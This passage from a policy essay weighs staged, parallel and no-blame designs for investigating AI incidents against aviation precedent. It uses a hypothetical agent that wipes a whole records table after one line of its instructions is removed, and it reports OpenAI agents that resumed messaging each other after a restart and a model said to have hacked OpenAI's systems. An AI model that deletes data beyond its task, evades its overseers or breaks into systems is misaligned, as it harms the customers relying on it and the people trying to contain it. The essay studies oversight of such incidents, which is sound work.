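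The three board members initially put the chance of deliberate wrongdoing at 20%. If they expect such an edit in 60% of deliberate cases and 5% of innocent ones, the chance rises to 75%. But if automatic updates make similar edits in 30% of innocent cases, it rises only to 33%. They therefore ask the provider, which has no stake in the answer, whether software could have made the edit. The provider replies that a person logged in to make it, which supports the 75% estimate. This exceeds the board's threshold of 62.5%, which allows for the candour they would lose by switching from a safety review, so they open an adversarial investigation of the developer.

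Safety interviews with the developer's staff stop, and each employee gets a warning and time to find a lawyer. The supplier's staff remain safety witnesses. The prosecutor's team receives the two versions of the instructions and obtains a warrant for the account's login records. The safety team restores the missing line to its copy, and the agent deletes records in 41 of 50 reruns. In most of those 41, it wipes the whole table, although the line mentions only failed entries. The instruction and the learned habit probably both contributed.

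If the login records show that the manager used the account, the prosecutor decides whether to charge him. If they show that a contractor restored an old version by mistake, the board members close the adversarial investigation and tell every witness in writing.

France's air-accident arrangement allows a similar return. Under the BEA's agreement with the justice ministry, a public prosecutor can at any time revoke the decision to open a judicial investigation. The authority that finishes first must notify the other and normally passes on the sealed evidence. But a French safety investigation continues throughout, so it doesn't have to regain witnesses' cooperation. When a staged AI inquiry returns to safety review, the developer's engineers will have spent weeks taking advice from lawyers and may never talk as freely again.

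### The same incident under three other designs

Suppose the manager did remove the line. How much investigators learn, and when, depends on the design.

| Finding | Staged | Parallel from the first day | Adversarial only | No-blame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six other customers have the same line | Day 2 | Late, if the engineer stays silent | Late, if the engineer stays silent | Day 2 |
| Somebody removed the line | Day 8 | Perhaps day 2, by warrant | Perhaps day 2, by warrant | Day 8 |
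| The manager did it | After day 10, if the evidence survives | Perhaps within days | Perhaps within days | Probably never |
| The model turns a small deletion into a large one | Yes, from reruns | Yes, from reruns | Only if the defence raises it | Yes, from reruns |

In parallel inquiries, prosecutors could search the manager's laptop on Tuesday. Under the staged protocol, he has more than a week to delete evidence from it, which is the main disadvantage of staging. But the engineer talks to investigators in the staged inquiry. If she knew on Monday that prosecutors were involved, she would probably say nothing until she had a lawyer, and six agents would keep deleting failed test records in the meantime.

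Investigators cannot always choose to stage an inquiry. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible, according to The Decoder. Victims can go to the police at any time, so even a staged protocol needs rules for parallel inquiries.

European aviation has used such rules for years, with mixed results. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2016) summarises a 2014 consultation with 27 member states and several industry and victims' groups. Most were satisfied with safety investigations in general, but Article 14, which protects witness statements, had often fallen short because in several countries it did little to limit judges' powers under national criminal procedure. ASD, the aerospace manufacturers' association, said the primacy of Italy's judiciary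 had caused problems in some investigations. The evidence is fairly limited, since only five states had needed to apply the article's balancing test.

A single adversarial inquiry would probably identify the manager and could then stop. A prosecutor needs the preservation order and the edit to convict him, but not an explanation of why the model wiped the whole table. His lawyers might blame the model, and then both sides would hire experts to argue about it. Even then, nobody would be responsible for warning the model's other users. If the contractor had made the edit, the case might close without any public account of what happened.

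A single no-blame inquiry could make the engineer the firmest promise. It would find the missing line and explain the large deletion, but it could report only that somebody had used a shared account. The manager would keep supervising the instructions for other medical suppliers unless the developer dismissed him. The inquiry also could not stop anybody else from investigating. If a state attorney general subpoenaed the developer in the second week, there would be parallel inquiries with no agreed firewall.

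The choice between staging and starting in parallel depends partly on how common deliberate wrongdoing is. Let π be the share of incidents that are deliberate, L the harm when witnesses fall silent because prosecutors are present from the start, and D the harm when an adversarial investigation starts late. Parallel inquiries cost L in every case. Staging costs D only in the deliberate cases, which averages πD. Staging is therefore better when πD < L, or

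π < L / D

If a late start does five times as much harm as lost candour, staging is better as long as fewer than 20% of incidents are deliberate. On the board members' starting estimate, the hospital supplier's case would be a tie. Early preservation reduces D, and halving D raises the limit to 40%. The formula slightly overstates the case for staging because it leaves out mistaken changes and witnesses who fall silent after a change. When an incident looks criminal from the outset, such as when somebody has demanded a ransom, starting in parallel is clearly better.

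### Whether the first promise is hollow

Pilots have some experience of promises like the engineer's. In the European Commission's consultation, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, called the criminalisation of air accidents its main concern and regretted that the regulation had not been "a shield against the misuse of safety information". Staging seems open to the same complaint. The engineer talks on Wednesday because nobody is trying to assign blame, but investigators are doing so by the following Thursday.

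The pilots' complaint, however, is about courts and others misusing protected material, which can happen without any change in the inquiry. Under the staged protocol, the change does not open Wednesday's statement to the prosecutor, which would have made the promise meaningless. The engineer still risks a prosecutor finding the same facts another way, as happens here through the backup. European experience also suggests that a statute has to bind criminal courts explicitly, because judges may otherwise follow their national codes.

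### Whether rules made for pilots suit powerful companies

Pilots share their passengers' danger and gain little by taking risks, whereas AI developers may profit from risk, control most of the evidence and can pay lawyers for years. Rules written to reassure pilots might therefore protect developers.

Barkett and colleagues' account of the Boeing 737 MAX supports this worry, though they do not criticize no-blame inquiries. Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, did much of the safety analysis that the agency was supposed to oversee. FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues conclude that even a strong safety culture inside a company needs independent oversight.

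Aviation's no-blame rules already cover powerful companies, though, including ASD members Airbus and Rolls-Royce. The rules are tolerable partly because other authorities certify aircraft in advance and can penalise or prosecute companies afterwards. AI has much less of this oversight, so a no-blame inquiry on its own would treat an AI developer more gently than an aircraft manufacturer.

The remedy is to protect what employees say and leave the company's records open to an adversarial investigator. Employees need the protection because they often foresaw the trouble. In all three disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, someone had raised concerns through the proper channels, and the organisation had followed its own procedures in overruling them.

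### Copies that keep running

Unlike a crashed aircraft, an AI model can fail again while investigators are still interviewing people, because other customers continue to use it. If 400 customers each run an agent on the same model for similar work, and each agent has a one in 2,000 chance of wiping its records on any given night, about 12 more deletions would be expected during a 60-day inquiry.

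A short pause may achieve little, as OpenAI's experience in July shows. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents once the company approved a restart, and within about a day some of the agents were exchanging messages again. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, adds that an even more capable model hacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and calls this far scarier than the attack on Hugging Face.

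Several politicians share the concern. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

This is a good objection to leaving a model alone during an inquiry, but not to staging. Restricting a model doesn't require accusing anyone, so the duty officer can do it on the first day, once somebody has copied the evidence, or earlier if people are in danger. The restriction should be the narrowest that prevents a repeat. Withdrawing the agent's permission to delete has little effect on the supplier, while switching the agent off might delay deliveries to hospitals. A handful of deletions in one kind of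 warehouse job would hardly justify withdrawing a model that millions of people use.

Restarting is harder to get right. OpenAI approved its own restart in July before it understood what the agents had been doing. After a serious incident, someone outside the developer should have to agree that the explanation is good enough before a restart. Developers will object to the delay, but OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, so a temporary halt is possible.

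### Who should decide

A developer should not decide whether it is a suspect. Barkett and colleagues make the general case by comparing AI companies with Boeing, because the companies write, carry out and enforce the safety policies meant to constrain them. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes xAI's policy as saying that the company "may notify" law enforcement about an imminent threat "if we determine it is warranted". The evaluation gives xAI half marks for its escalation procedures, partly because of that wording.

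The alternatives have weaknesses of their own.

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes | Knows the system best | None when it may be the suspect |
| Regulator | Days, once it hears of the incident | Behind the developers | Separate from the developer, but its own decisions may be in question |
| Independent board | Days with a duty officer, otherwise weeks | Must hire or borrow it | High if its funding and appointments are secure |
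| Court | Hours for an urgent warrant, otherwise weeks or months | Relies on experts | Highest |

The developer should keep the power to stop an agent because it can act quickly. A regulator may learn of the deletion too late. If it heard only through a report due within 15 days, the staged inquiry could already have turned into an adversarial investigation on day 10. The FAA's treatment of its own engineers also shows that regulators can grow close to the companies they oversee.

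An independent board is the best choice for handling the change from safety review to adversarial investigation, provided that it has enough staff. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed a cyber and AI review board, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Experience in aviation suggests that such a board could still lack capacity or independence once created. In a European consultation, the safety investigators of Portugal, Luxembourg and Romania thought they lacked the capacity to handle a major accident. Victims' associations in Spain and France doubted that their national investigators were independent, and the Spanish group said that the transport ministry still controlled Spain's investigators.

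Expertise may be the bigger difficulty for an AI board. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate the most advanced models by building them, so the expertise is concentrated at the developers. They want outside evaluators to have funding that doesn't come from the companies they assess. This seems feasible, since METR announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly for investigating AI incidents. A board could borrow such specialists to explain the evidence but let only its own members vote.

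Courts are too slow and know too little about AI to run the whole process, but a judge should approve searches and any release of a protected statement. In France, a public prosecutor decides whether to open a judicial investigation. The prosecutor faces no deadline and does not need the safety investigators' consent. This is simple and can be quick, but nobody has to weigh the damage to the safety investigation before the judicial one begins.

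A prosecutor might open a case that the board had voted against. Under the French arrangement, when the magistrate and the BEA disagree about how the European regulation applies, or accuse each other of obstruction, they write a joint statement setting out the dispute and the decisions that followed. The BEA can send the statement to the competent European bodies, and it can be submitted to a court if necessary. An AI board could copy this procedure. A judge who later had to rule on the evidence would then know what each side had wanted and when, though the statement would not settle the dispute.
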